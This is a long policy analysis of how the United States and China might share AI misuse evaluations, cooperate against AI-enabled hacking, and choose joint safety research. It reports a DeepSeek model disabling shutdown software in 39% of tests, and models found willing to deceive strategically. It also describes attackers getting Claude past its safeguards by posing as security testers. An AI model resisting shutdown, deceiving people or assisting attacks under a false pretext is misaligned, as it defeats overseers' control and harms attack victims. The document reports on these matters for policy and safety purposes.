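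Someone must also set a threshold, the score at which a developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Finally, testers check whether the safeguards work. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak, but it didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. That finding could help Z.ai improve its model, but it could also show criminals how to get the model to help with an attack.

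### Why a hacking test can also teach hacking

A test of hacking ability can help train that ability into a model, according to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND. ExploitBench, a public test that CAISI used on GLM-5.2, illustrates why. It gives the model 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each. The test scores each attack against 16 signs of progress, from crashing the software to taking control of it.

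A developer could have its model attempt such tasks thousands of times and reward every attempt that made more progress. Companies already train models to write ordinary code in a similar way. Any developer can do this with ExploitBench, since it is public, but a government that handed over a private test would give its rival new training tasks with automatic scoring. Sharing the test would also spoil it, because a model that has practised on the tasks will score well whatever its real ability.

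Laboratory studies are much less useful for training, since each attempt takes people hours or days. The danger in biology is what a human reader might learn. For example, a list of questions with correct answers could help someone complete a step they had been stuck on.

### A ladder of exchange

The two governments could begin with the safest information and move to riskier kinds only if the earlier exchanges went well.

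| What they share | What the receiver gains | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories, such as "help with biological weapons" | agreement on what to discuss | little beyond the sender's priorities |
| Testing procedure, such as group sizes, comparisons and laboratory security | better tests at home | general testing skill |
| Thresholds | a common idea of what is too dangerous | how close to the line a developer can go |
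| Summary results on the sender's own models | a warning that a dangerous ability now exists | how far ahead the sender is, and which model is worth stealing |
| Results on the other side's open-weight models | a warning about a danger the developer missed | the testers' skill, and which model a criminal should download |
| Test items: questions, answers and tasks | the ability to repeat the test exactly | dangerous knowledge and training material |

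The two sides should find it easy to agree on categories. Tsinghua CISS, where Xiao Qian is deputy director, calls AI-enabled cyber risks and biological misuse "logical starting points" for cooperation, and most American lists include both. The two sides would still need to establish whether each means uplift (how much a model helps someone cause harm) or forbidden content.

Some thresholds are already public. According to GCSP, a Chinese standards framework has a separate tier for models trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations, and a draft American bill would set a similar threshold. These thresholds only determine which models deserve close testing. The score at which a model fails is more sensitive, and the two sides could start by describing it in words, such as "lets a person with basic training complete work that normally needs a specialist".

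The two sides could arguably share results on each other's open-weight models earlier in the ladder. Anyone can download such a model, so a report on it reveals nothing secret about how its developer built it. The main risk is that publicly identifying a model as unusually helpful with weapons would guide terrorists to it. The testers should therefore tell the other government privately first.

That notice would be most valuable before the developer releases the weights. Chinese companies sometimes delay that release. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is long enough to run a hacking test and send a private message, but probably too short for a laboratory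 study.

### Can testers share the method without the findings?

Knight and Singer argue in Foreign Affairs that Washington and Beijing should concentrate on "how to look for risks rather than the specifics of what they find". They reason that a person could misuse a model from either country anywhere in the world, and that neither country can fully defend itself against sophisticated misuse, so each gains if the other tests well. Testers can explain how to run a good experiment without revealing what makes a model dangerous.

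Knight and Singer propose that the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses. They could compare ways of using other models in place of human experts, testing agents that write code or browse the internet, and keeping wet-lab studies safe. Each side would keep secret its specific tactics and the biological or chemical knowledge that makes a model unsafe. They would also discuss content filters and usage restrictions, but no safeguards that require access to a model's inner workings.

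The plan depends on separating method from content, which is easier in biology than in hacking. An American scientist can explain how to divide volunteers into groups and choose a harmless stand-in without naming any pathogen. In a cyber test, much of the method is the software that presents the task and grades the attempt, which a developer could use to train a model. Sheehan also thinks that testing for an ability can be close to building it in some areas, and would move to broader discussion if technical exchanges proved too risky.

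RAND is more cautious, and suggests that Washington may be safer avoiding technical cooperation. Some safety methods have other uses. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, for example, and the raters could as easily reward Communist Party ideology as freedom and equality. Safety research can also produce ideas that make models more efficient. RAND would prefer that the two governments discuss risk-management frameworks, how to define red lines, incident reporting, and lessons from running a safety institute. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) likewise argues that the danger depends on the area of cooperation.

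RAND also worries that even harmless-looking exchanges could give China better "seatbelts and brakes" and so lead it to put AI into more weapons and critical systems, where AI would still be unreliable. American officials had a similar fear when they decided against giving Pakistan permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They thought the extra control might lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Washington did share the technology with the Soviet Union, after a history of contact between experts on both sides.

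This worry is weaker for misuse tests than for techniques that make a model more dependable, because knowing how to measure whether a model helps a terrorist does not make it better at guiding a missile. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods anyway, but argues that even a few months' delay could matter. That possible delay is a good reason to protect elicitation methods, which improve performance on many kinds of task, but a much weaker reason to protect a laboratory safety protocol.

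Knight and Singer's rule would prevent either side from warning the other about a particular model, because the two sides would never share what they find. The rule needs an exception that lets each side report a model that has crossed a threshold, in enough detail for the other to act.

### What each side can test now

CAISI has published the most detailed evaluations of Chinese models. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to then, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took its place in the spring of 2026. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine tests in five fields, including two tests that developers were unlikely to have trained on, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of hacking challenges, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

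The British government's AI Security Institute joined CAISI to test Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

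The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows only that the model could attack small, badly protected systems once someone had given it access.

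American officials have nothing as detailed from Chinese testers about frontier misuse. In the best-known Chinese study, from July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas of frontier risk. Knight and Singer write that the laboratory found biological and chemical risks in most of the models, and signs that several would deceive people strategically. The laboratory's framework with the research group Concordia AI calls for testing for extreme-risk capabilities before release, according to GCSP.

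Chinese companies publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies up to 15 September 2026 and found specific safety results for 31 (3.6%), according to Arab48 (2026). Only nine of the 31 had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis cautioned that companies may run tests without publishing the results. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests. He adds that Z.ai took down its public list of security flaws found by GLM-5.3 and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

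Independent testing has begun in Beijing. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model in October through the company's public interface, with no special access or funding. When warned that shutdown was near, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but this fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The evaluation tested control rather than biological or cyber misuse, but a group that can run it could probably learn to run misuse tests too.

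China is not part of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the main Western forum for developing common testing practices, which began work in November 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that China was left out. The UK–US report on Kimi K3 shows that close partners can test a Chinese model together without Chinese testers taking part.

Beijing has reason to be wary of American test results. Cai Cuihong has already rejected the idea that one country's tests could prove compliance with international standards. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partners published a report on the spread of Chinese models through the American economy. They compared the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and warned that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the models' risks (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Officials in Beijing could easily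 conclude that a CAISI test is the first step towards a ban.

Chinese claims about capability also often differ from CAISI's. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models about two months old. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the best models at about 3%, the lowest on record. The article was not responding to CAISI, and its figure may not conflict with CAISI's, since a small difference in scores can correspond to a lag of several months. An exchange about misuse should avoid this argument, because a sufficiently dangerous model is a concern regardless of which country is ahead.

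### One record for a biological test

Suppose American testers study an open-weight Chinese model that is already on the internet. They recruit 40 volunteers with basic laboratory training and give half of them the model. Everyone attempts the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. Nine of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with five of the 20 without it.

The record they send to Beijing could fit on one page.

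| Field | What the testers fill in | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | name, version, date of download | nothing |
| Risk category | help with a biological weapon | the pathogen or weapon they had in mind |
| Participants | 40 people, basic training, random groups | names and employers |
| Comparison | model plus published literature, against literature alone | which publications helped |
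| Task | harmless stand-in, five days, independent marking | the procedure and its steps |
| Settings | built-in refusals active, no added filter, computing budget | prompts and jailbreaks |
| Effort | 200 hours of work on elicitation | what the testers learned from it |
| Result | 9 of 20 against 5 of 20 | which steps became easier, and all transcripts |
| Uncertainty | difference of 20 points, plausible range from −9 to +49 | nothing |
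| Threshold | not clearly crossed, larger test needed | nothing |
| Request | repeat the test and reply within 60 days | nothing |

The most important detail to leave out is the list of steps that became easier. That list would help Chinese developers repair the model, but it would also show exactly where the model removes an obstacle to making a weapon. CAISI already does something similar when it publishes how often a model answers its biology questions but keeps the questions private. The result can still cause harm if it becomes public, so both sides would have to keep the whole record confidential.

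Scores depend on the test settings. CAISI's July assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the later report with the British scored it at 24%. A Chinese tester who got a third number would need to know how the Americans had run the model before deciding that someone had made a mistake.

The uncertainty field may be the most useful to Beijing. With only 20 people in each group, a difference of 20 points could be due to chance, and testers would need around 90 per group to have a good chance of detecting a real effect of that size. If Chinese scientists repeated the test and got the same result, the combined range would narrow to roughly 0 to 40 points. Large laboratory studies are slow and expensive, and a common procedure would let each country learn from studies it hadn't paid for. China-US Focus published a similar argument for "cross-benchmarking".

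Even if Beijing doubted the result, it could use the record to ask the developer to add safeguards to the next version and to ask Chinese hosting companies to filter biological requests, though it could not recall the version already online.

### Does unequal skill make the trade one-sided?

American critics could fairly object that US testers would do most of the sharing. Knight and Singer themselves say that China lacks comparable technical infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks, and that cooperation is only as valuable as what both sides contribute. Few Chinese results have been published, so it is hard to know how much Beijing could share in return.

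But the United States benefits from an exchange even if it learns nothing new, as long as the shared material improves tests more than it improves models. The House report finds that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, so the United States benefits directly if Chinese developers get better at finding dangerous abilities before release.

The United States could also learn from China, which has four years of experience with mandatory registration and testing. Sheehan expects some future breakthroughs in testing may come from Chinese researchers. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures in a column republished by Jewish World Review. This growth suggests the difference in skill may shrink, though a count of papers doesn't measure their quality.

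American evaluators can test leading Chinese models more easily than Chinese evaluators can test American ones. Almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can download and test them without permission. The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese testers can't produce a report on them like the one on GLM-5.2. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. If Washington wants Beijing to take its findings seriously, it will probably have to offer summary results on American models in return, such as whether a model crossed a biological threshold and what kind of safeguard the developer added.

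If both sides reported their findings on the same form, each could judge the quality of the other's tests even if they were not equally skilled. If Beijing returned a record with no comparison group or no estimate of uncertainty, American experts would learn that the test was weak. They could then explain how to add a comparison group, which would give away very little. They should not explain how to get more out of the model, because the American lead matters most in that skill and a rival could use it for far more than safety.

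## Can they cooperate on AI-enabled hacking while accusing each other of it?

Washington and Beijing can compare tests for AI misuse because both fear terrorists and criminals, but on hacking they also fear each other. They can still cooperate on measures that would help both sides even if every accusation were true. The best of these is repairing open-source software, since a repaired program keeps out both spies and criminals. A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups would achieve less, because anyone can download most of the leading Chinese models. A promise to spare civilian infrastructure would be the least reliable of the three, though the easiest to announce.

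### What each side accuses the other of

The most serious American charge concerns a group known as Volt Typhoon. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that Chinese state hackers had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers repeatedly stole passwords but did little else, whereas spies would normally look for information to take. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

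Salt Typhoon looks more like ordinary espionage, which both governments practise and neither has promised to stop. In *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025), agencies from 13 countries linked the campaign's break-ins at telecoms companies and other organisations since at least 2021 to three Chinese companies that serve the army and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The agencies said the stolen data could help Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world.

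Anthropic added AI to the accusations in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, a handful of which succeeded. The operators told Anthropic's Claude model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as when to use stolen passwords, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Claude also made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

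Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publish its evidence linking the operators to the state. Its account is good evidence of how the attack worked, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for who was behind it.

China makes similar charges against the United States. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. The ministry said the NSA had stolen information from staff phones in 2022, then used 42 kinds of cyberweapon against the center's networks in 2023 and 2024 (Fortune, 2025). It warned that damage there could have disrupted communications, finance and power.

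Beijing now describes this attack much as Washington describes Volt Typhoon. In August 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the NSA had been preparing for future destructive attacks and that Washington had never responded to the charge (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). The Chinese security company 360 also told Feng that clues from attacks on the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin pointed to an NSA unit.

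Beijing's answer on Volt Typhoon is much weaker. CVERC (2024), China's computer virus response centre, called the group an American invention in three reports published with the security company 360 and a state laboratory. In *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs endorsed the reports' claim that Volt Typhoon was an international ransomware gang. Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024) found that two of the three companies cited in the second report said it had misrepresented their research. In *China’s Influence Ops*, SentinelLABS, the research arm of an American security firm, found no new evidence in the third report.

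More public evidence supports the American charges. US agencies publish technical details that network defenders can check, and twelve other governments signed the Salt Typhoon advisory, although all of them are friendly to Washington. China's charges against the NSA rely mainly on its own agencies and 360, but nobody seriously disputes that the United States hacks Chinese targets. After reports in December 2026 that China-linked hackers had breached American agencies, Trump said "We spy on China, they spy on us", according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*.

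Neither government will admit to preparing sabotage, and neither is likely to stop spying. A joint measure has to be useful anyway.

### What happened to the 2015 agreement on commercial theft?

In September 2015, Obama and Xi tried to separate unacceptable hacking from ordinary espionage. Each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies (quoted in Kimmel). The promise did not cover spying for national security. The two governments also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline.

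Within a month of the agreement, the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that China-linked hackers had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies, starting the day after it was reached. In June 2016, another security firm, FireEye, reported that successful break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. Both reports could be right, because CrowdStrike described attempts against its customers and FireEye counted successful break-ins.

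The agreement probably did not cause the whole fall, because FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. It suggested other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American pressure such as the charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. The hackers may also have become more selective and harder to detect, in which case known intrusions would have fallen faster than actual ones.

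Still, the agreement probably had some effect. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said in November 2018 that Chinese hacking had dropped sharply after 2015, but that China was by then well outside the agreement's limits. The next month, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing data from companies around the world in association with the Ministry of State Security. The trade war had started that year, so Beijing had less to gain from accommodating Washington. The cybercrime dialogue had also lapsed after a single round under Trump in 2017.

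The best explanation is that Xi agreed when American pressure was high and much of the hacking was already in decline, and that the promise lost its force when relations worsened. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge "intent". If a hacker steals the design of a jet engine, a Chinese official could say the air force wanted it, an American official could reply that a state-owned manufacturer will build it, and both might be telling the truth.

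A promise about AI-enabled hacking would have the same weakness if it depended on the attacker's motive. Promises to leave certain systems alone or repair certain software do not require anyone to prove a motive.

### Why Claude Mythos changed the discussion

The attackers who used Claude in 2025 relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, and Claude mainly added speed and scale. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for reviving government talks on AI risk. Chinese banks and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, so a model that can find new flaws endangers both countries, whoever controls it.

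Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which by July had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. They use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers have a model as good. No Chinese institution takes part, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

The main reason is that a model can't reliably tell a defender from an attacker. If Mythos helped a Chinese bank find a flaw in its server software, the same answer could help a hacker attack an American bank that runs the same software. The attackers of 2025 got past Claude's safeguards by posing as defenders. Even if Anthropic trusted a Chinese bank, it could not check what the bank would have to hand over to the state. Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, says sharing such a model is "politically radioactive"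 in Washington. Export orders have since limited the strongest version to approved American users.

Chinese institutions still benefit when a Glasswing member finds a flaw in shared software and the software's maintainers publish the fix, but not when a member repairs its own private systems. Americans may also now know about flaws in software that Chinese hospitals use. This gives Beijing an obvious reason to develop an equivalent model and to want some assurance about what happens to the flaws that Mythos finds.

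### A protocol against non-state hackers

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Neither government has published one.

In a basic version of the protocol, developers in both countries would take the same steps in parallel. They would check who their customers were, watch for signs of an attack, close hackers' accounts, and protect their models' parameters from theft. Washington would gain if Chinese companies kept criminals off their services, even though the protocol would not stop Chinese spies from using the same models.

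Exchanging names would be harder. If Anthropic detected a hacking group, Washington could tell Beijing which accounts the group used and how the company noticed them. But if the group worked for the Ministry of State Security, that information would help it avoid detection next time. The two sides could safely share general warning signs, such as an account that sends thousands of requests faster than any person could. They should share names only when they have strong evidence that a group is criminal rather than state-run.

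FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) shows how difficult it is to tell whom hackers are working for. It traces QTFY to a private company in Nanjing. QTFY did business with units of the Ministry of State Security, and its members included former soldiers. But they also bought and sold hacking tools and access to victims' networks on freelance markets. In June 2021, the group scanned a US children's hospital for weaknesses. The advisory doesn't show whether an official or a paying customer asked for the scan, or whether the hackers were looking for something to sell.

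Investigators need three kinds of evidence to separate a state attack from a criminal one. Technical traces can connect an attack to a group, and company records and payments can connect the group to people. Only evidence of who gave the orders can connect those people to a government. The suspected government or a foreign spy agency usually holds that evidence, and the agency does not want to reveal how it was obtained. QTFY's clients included state bodies, so showing that QTFY carried out an attack would not settle whether the state had ordered it.

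AI is making even the first kind of evidence harder to collect. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 systems over four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records (Lee 2026, *Dark models*). The attackers built their tool from two open-source frameworks, and the Israeli firm Dream, Lee's source for the details, could not work out which model it used. When many groups use the same free tools, investigators have fewer distinctive habits to recognise. A company that runs a closed model at least has records of each account.

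Open-weight models are the biggest gap in the protocol. Someone who has downloaded a model needs no account, so the developer has no customer to check or service to cut off. Lee, citing the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, writes that state-linked Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work. Criminals can download the same models. Washington cannot credibly ask Beijing to stop releasing them, because the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish open models too.

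The protocol could still cover the weeks before release. Developers would test each model's hacking ability, strengthen its refusals, and warn the makers of software it could attack. Z.ai did some of this when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. These steps would do little more than delay misuse. If open Chinese models stay about eight months behind the best American ones, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, criminals will be able to download models as capable of hacking as today's closely guarded ones within a year or so.

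Bessent himself seems to have moved on. On 20 November, he said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times. A lead helps defenders who have access to the better model, but attackers can still use the older one.

### Repairing open-source software together

Maintainers can fix a software flaw without knowing who the attacker is. Once users install the fix, the NSA, the Ministry of State Security and criminals can no longer exploit the flaw. This is probably why the former officials in Kimmel's poll thought software repair more feasible than most topics.

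Hackers can exploit a software flaw from its discovery until everyone has installed the fix. China's government learns of flaws early because its rules have, since September 2021, required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rules also bar people who find an unpublished flaw from giving the details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker.

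| Stage | Who knows about the flaw | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's model finds the flaw | the researcher | the researcher sells it |
| The researcher tells the maintainers | a few volunteers | they have no time to fix it |
| A Chinese company whose product uses the program reports it | Chinese state agencies | an agency uses it before the fix is ready |
| The maintainers publish a fix | everyone | attackers study the fix and attack those who have not installed it |
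| Users install the fix | everyone | old equipment gets no fix and stays open |

The worry about the third stage has some basis. According to the FBI, NSA and CNMF, as of September 2021, the month the rules took effect, a state testing centre was passing flaws to a bureau of the Ministry of State Security for review before publication. The agencies do not say how often the bureau used these flaws for spying.

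A case from that autumn shows the pressure on companies. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source program that a huge number of other programs use to keep records, and told its volunteer maintainers. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. QTFY was using the flaw by December, the month it became public, but so were many criminals, so this is not evidence that the group learned of it from the state.

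American agencies also keep some flaws secret for spying, after an internal review that weighs the benefit against the danger to the public. But American law does not require private researchers to hand their discoveries to the government first. In a joint project, sending unrepaired flaws to a Chinese partner would therefore be riskier for the United States than sending them to an American partner would be for China.

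The two sides could avoid this by never sending flaws to each other. Researchers in each country would use their own models and report directly to the program's maintainers, which Chinese rules appear to permit. In a joint statement, both governments could commit to publishing fixes for everyone and not asking maintainers to delay them. Each could also pay for maintainers' time, since AI tools may find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them. Officials quoted in the Hindustan Times fear that rushed repairs could cause outages. None of this would require China to have access to Mythos or the United States to trust Chinese agencies.

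Neither government could check whether the other was keeping software flaws secret. But a government that did so could lose the use of them at any time, because the other country's researchers could find the same flaws and have them repaired. That gives each side some reason to cooperate, although both intelligence services may resist because they would lose ways into foreign networks.

Finding new flaws is also only part of preventing break-ins. The agencies that investigated Salt Typhoon had not seen the hackers use any unknown flaw. The hackers had "considerable success" with weaknesses that were already public. Volt Typhoon hid its traffic by sending it through home and office routers that their makers no longer supported. A list of the most attacked known flaws, with help for small hospitals and water companies to fix them, might prevent more break-ins than a new model would. The two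 governments could publish that list without sharing anything secret.

### Could they promise to spare hospitals and water systems?

The United States and China already accept a general rule against this kind of sabotage. In 2015, their experts joined a United Nations report that said states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. If the American account is right, Volt Typhoon's hackers entered such systems but had not yet damaged them, so they may not have broken the letter of the rule.

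The two governments would therefore have to agree on whether a new promise covers hidden access. A ban on damage alone would let both militaries prepare attacks in peacetime. A ban on access would be more valuable, but spying and preparation for sabotage begin the same way, with stolen passwords and a hidden way back in. American agencies inferred from Volt Typhoon's choice of targets and lack of interest in data that it was preparing for sabotage. Beijing has rejected that inference and could do so again.

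The promise should apply whatever the purpose of the hacking, as the 2015 agreement should have. It could name a few kinds of system that neither government may enter for any reason. Neither military would agree to a list that covered everything. A port or a telephone network in Guam would matter in a war over Taiwan, and the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had hinted that the infrastructure hacking was linked to American support for Taiwan. Hospitals and water treatment plants have less military value, so they are the most likely to be included.

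A joint measure on AI-enabled hacking would cover the conduct of the two governments suspected of it, so it needs a test they cannot easily evade. The victim would have to find the intruder, show the other government enough to identify the activity, and ask it to stop the activity. The accused government could then blame criminals. In December 2015, for example, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua said the theft of millions of American government personnel records had turned out to be a criminal case. American officials suspected the Chinese state, and outsiders had no way to check.

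Each government could instead accept responsibility for people and companies under its control, no matter who hired them. Beijing would have to stop a Nanjing contractor that hacked an American hospital, without first admitting that the Chinese government was a customer. Washington would have the same duty if an American company or agency were responsible. The duty can't depend on where an attack appears to come from, because QTFY worked mainly through rented servers outside China and hijacked devices.

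A government could still stop one hacking group and send another, but the American side would at least know whether a specific complaint had produced a result, which it never could under the 2015 promise. An agreed list would also create the risk that an AI agent accidentally entering a listed hospital's network would look like a broken promise. The agreement would need to require notice of such accidents through the incident channel.

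The United States would likely start by complaining about QTFY, which American agencies say targeted a US water district in February 2026. China would want the National Time Service Center on the list, and the United States would have to decide whether to give up access it has never admitted having.

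## Which safety research can rivals do together?

Americans and Chinese can repair the same software without working together, but AI safety research gains more from contact because scientists learn from each other's methods as well as from finished papers. The safest subjects for joint work are common standards and ways to check claims about AI systems, followed by the study of open-weight models. Shared computing clusters and joint tests for dangerous abilities are the riskiest. The law in both countries allows much of the safer work, but many scientists don't attempt it because they fear how their own governments will react.

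### How joint work can do harm

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues compared areas of safety research on four dangers of working with a rival. Joint work can make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety methods also improve performance. It can help the rival catch up. It can expose secrets outside AI, since scientists who study how well a model could attack a power grid need to know where the grid is weak. And it can let a hostile partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a concealed way in) in software that both sides use.

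| Area | Raises AI ability everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols: written procedures and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations: finding out what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
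| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols did best because they record what experts already know. Verification did well because a verifier checks a claim someone has already made, while an evaluator tries to discover something new. If a company says it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verification method can check that claim without revealing anything else about the model. The two sides can also agree beforehand on how much a method may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

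Evaluations did worse because they involve elicitation methods and knowledge about weapons, the two things that make misuse findings hard to share. Infrastructure has too many uses, since a partner that receives computers for safety research can also use them to train a more powerful model.

These ratings are judgements, and no area was rated worse than moderate, so the differences are small. All 22 authors worked at institutions outside China, and a Chinese group might have rated verification as more dangerous, given Cai's objections to intrusive audits. Bucknall and colleagues rated only the dangers and left the benefits to later research. Writing protocols is safe partly because it involves little new research.

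### Five projects and how a rival could misuse them

The two countries have begun to develop a common vocabulary. Brookings and Tsinghua's security center published a joint glossary of AI terms in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus' prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Its author complains that there is no mechanism for bringing these definitions into the US standards agency's work.

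A more useful next step would be a protocol for AI agents. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs a United Nations telecoms initiative on agent identity, suggested that Chinese and American firms work with European partners on one, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). If every agent carried a checkable label naming its operator, a hospital in Wuhan that encountered an agent would know whom to contact about it. But an attacker could leave the label off or steal someone else's, so a label could not prove innocence. Companies could also try to write their own designs into the standard and profit from it. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese firms doing this in telecoms, though they consider it an exception.

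The two sides could jointly develop a way to verify how much computing power a company used to train a model. The method itself would probably not improve anyone's AI, but a partner might learn how the other's chips work or how it guards its data centres, or might hide a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing the risk of hidden flaws by developing the method in public and paying outsiders to look for them. A strong reason to accept the remaining risk is that neither government would trust a checking tool that the other had built alone. American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which helped the two governments make progress on limiting nuclear tests.

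Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate it, but their four dangers apply. If both teams study an open-weight model, neither gives away a secret. The findings could still help criminals, because identifying the internal signal that makes a model refuse dangerous requests also shows them what to switch off. Deception is a better subject, because a method for detecting when a model is hiding something would help both countries and offer little to an attacker. Scientists from both sides discussed deception in Shanghai in July 2025 at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings.

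Alignment research, which tries to make models do what people intend, is harder to share because some of its methods also improve performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human ratings. It made models more polite and less harmful, but also turned them into products people wanted to use. A rival could use the next such method to build a better commercial or military system.

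American and Chinese testers could share evaluation software more safely than the tests themselves, because each side could keep its own questions secret. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes one such tool, Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation publishes another, Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has used both in a trial. A partner could tamper with the code, so each side should inspect it and run its own copy.

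Bucknall and colleagues also discuss an international computing cluster for safety research, modelled on large scientific projects such as CERN. This is not feasible under present US–China relations, since the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips in November 2026.

### Who could measure 25% against 2%?

Sheehan proposes sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability. This rule is sound in principle, but neither safety nor capability has a unit of measurement, so his figures of 25% for safety and 2% for capability could describe very different results.

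Suppose a technique cuts the share of dangerous requests that a model answers by 25%, from 8% to 6%, and also makes an AI agent 2% more reliable, so that it gets each step of a task right 99% of the time instead of 97%. An attacker who can try 50 times, with the same chance each time, would still succeed at least once in about 95% of cases, compared with 98% before. But if any mistake ruins the task, the agent's chance of finishing a 50-step job would rise from about 22% to about 61%. Sharing this technique would be a mistake because it improves capability much more than safety, even though the headline figures of 25% and 2% suggest the opposite.

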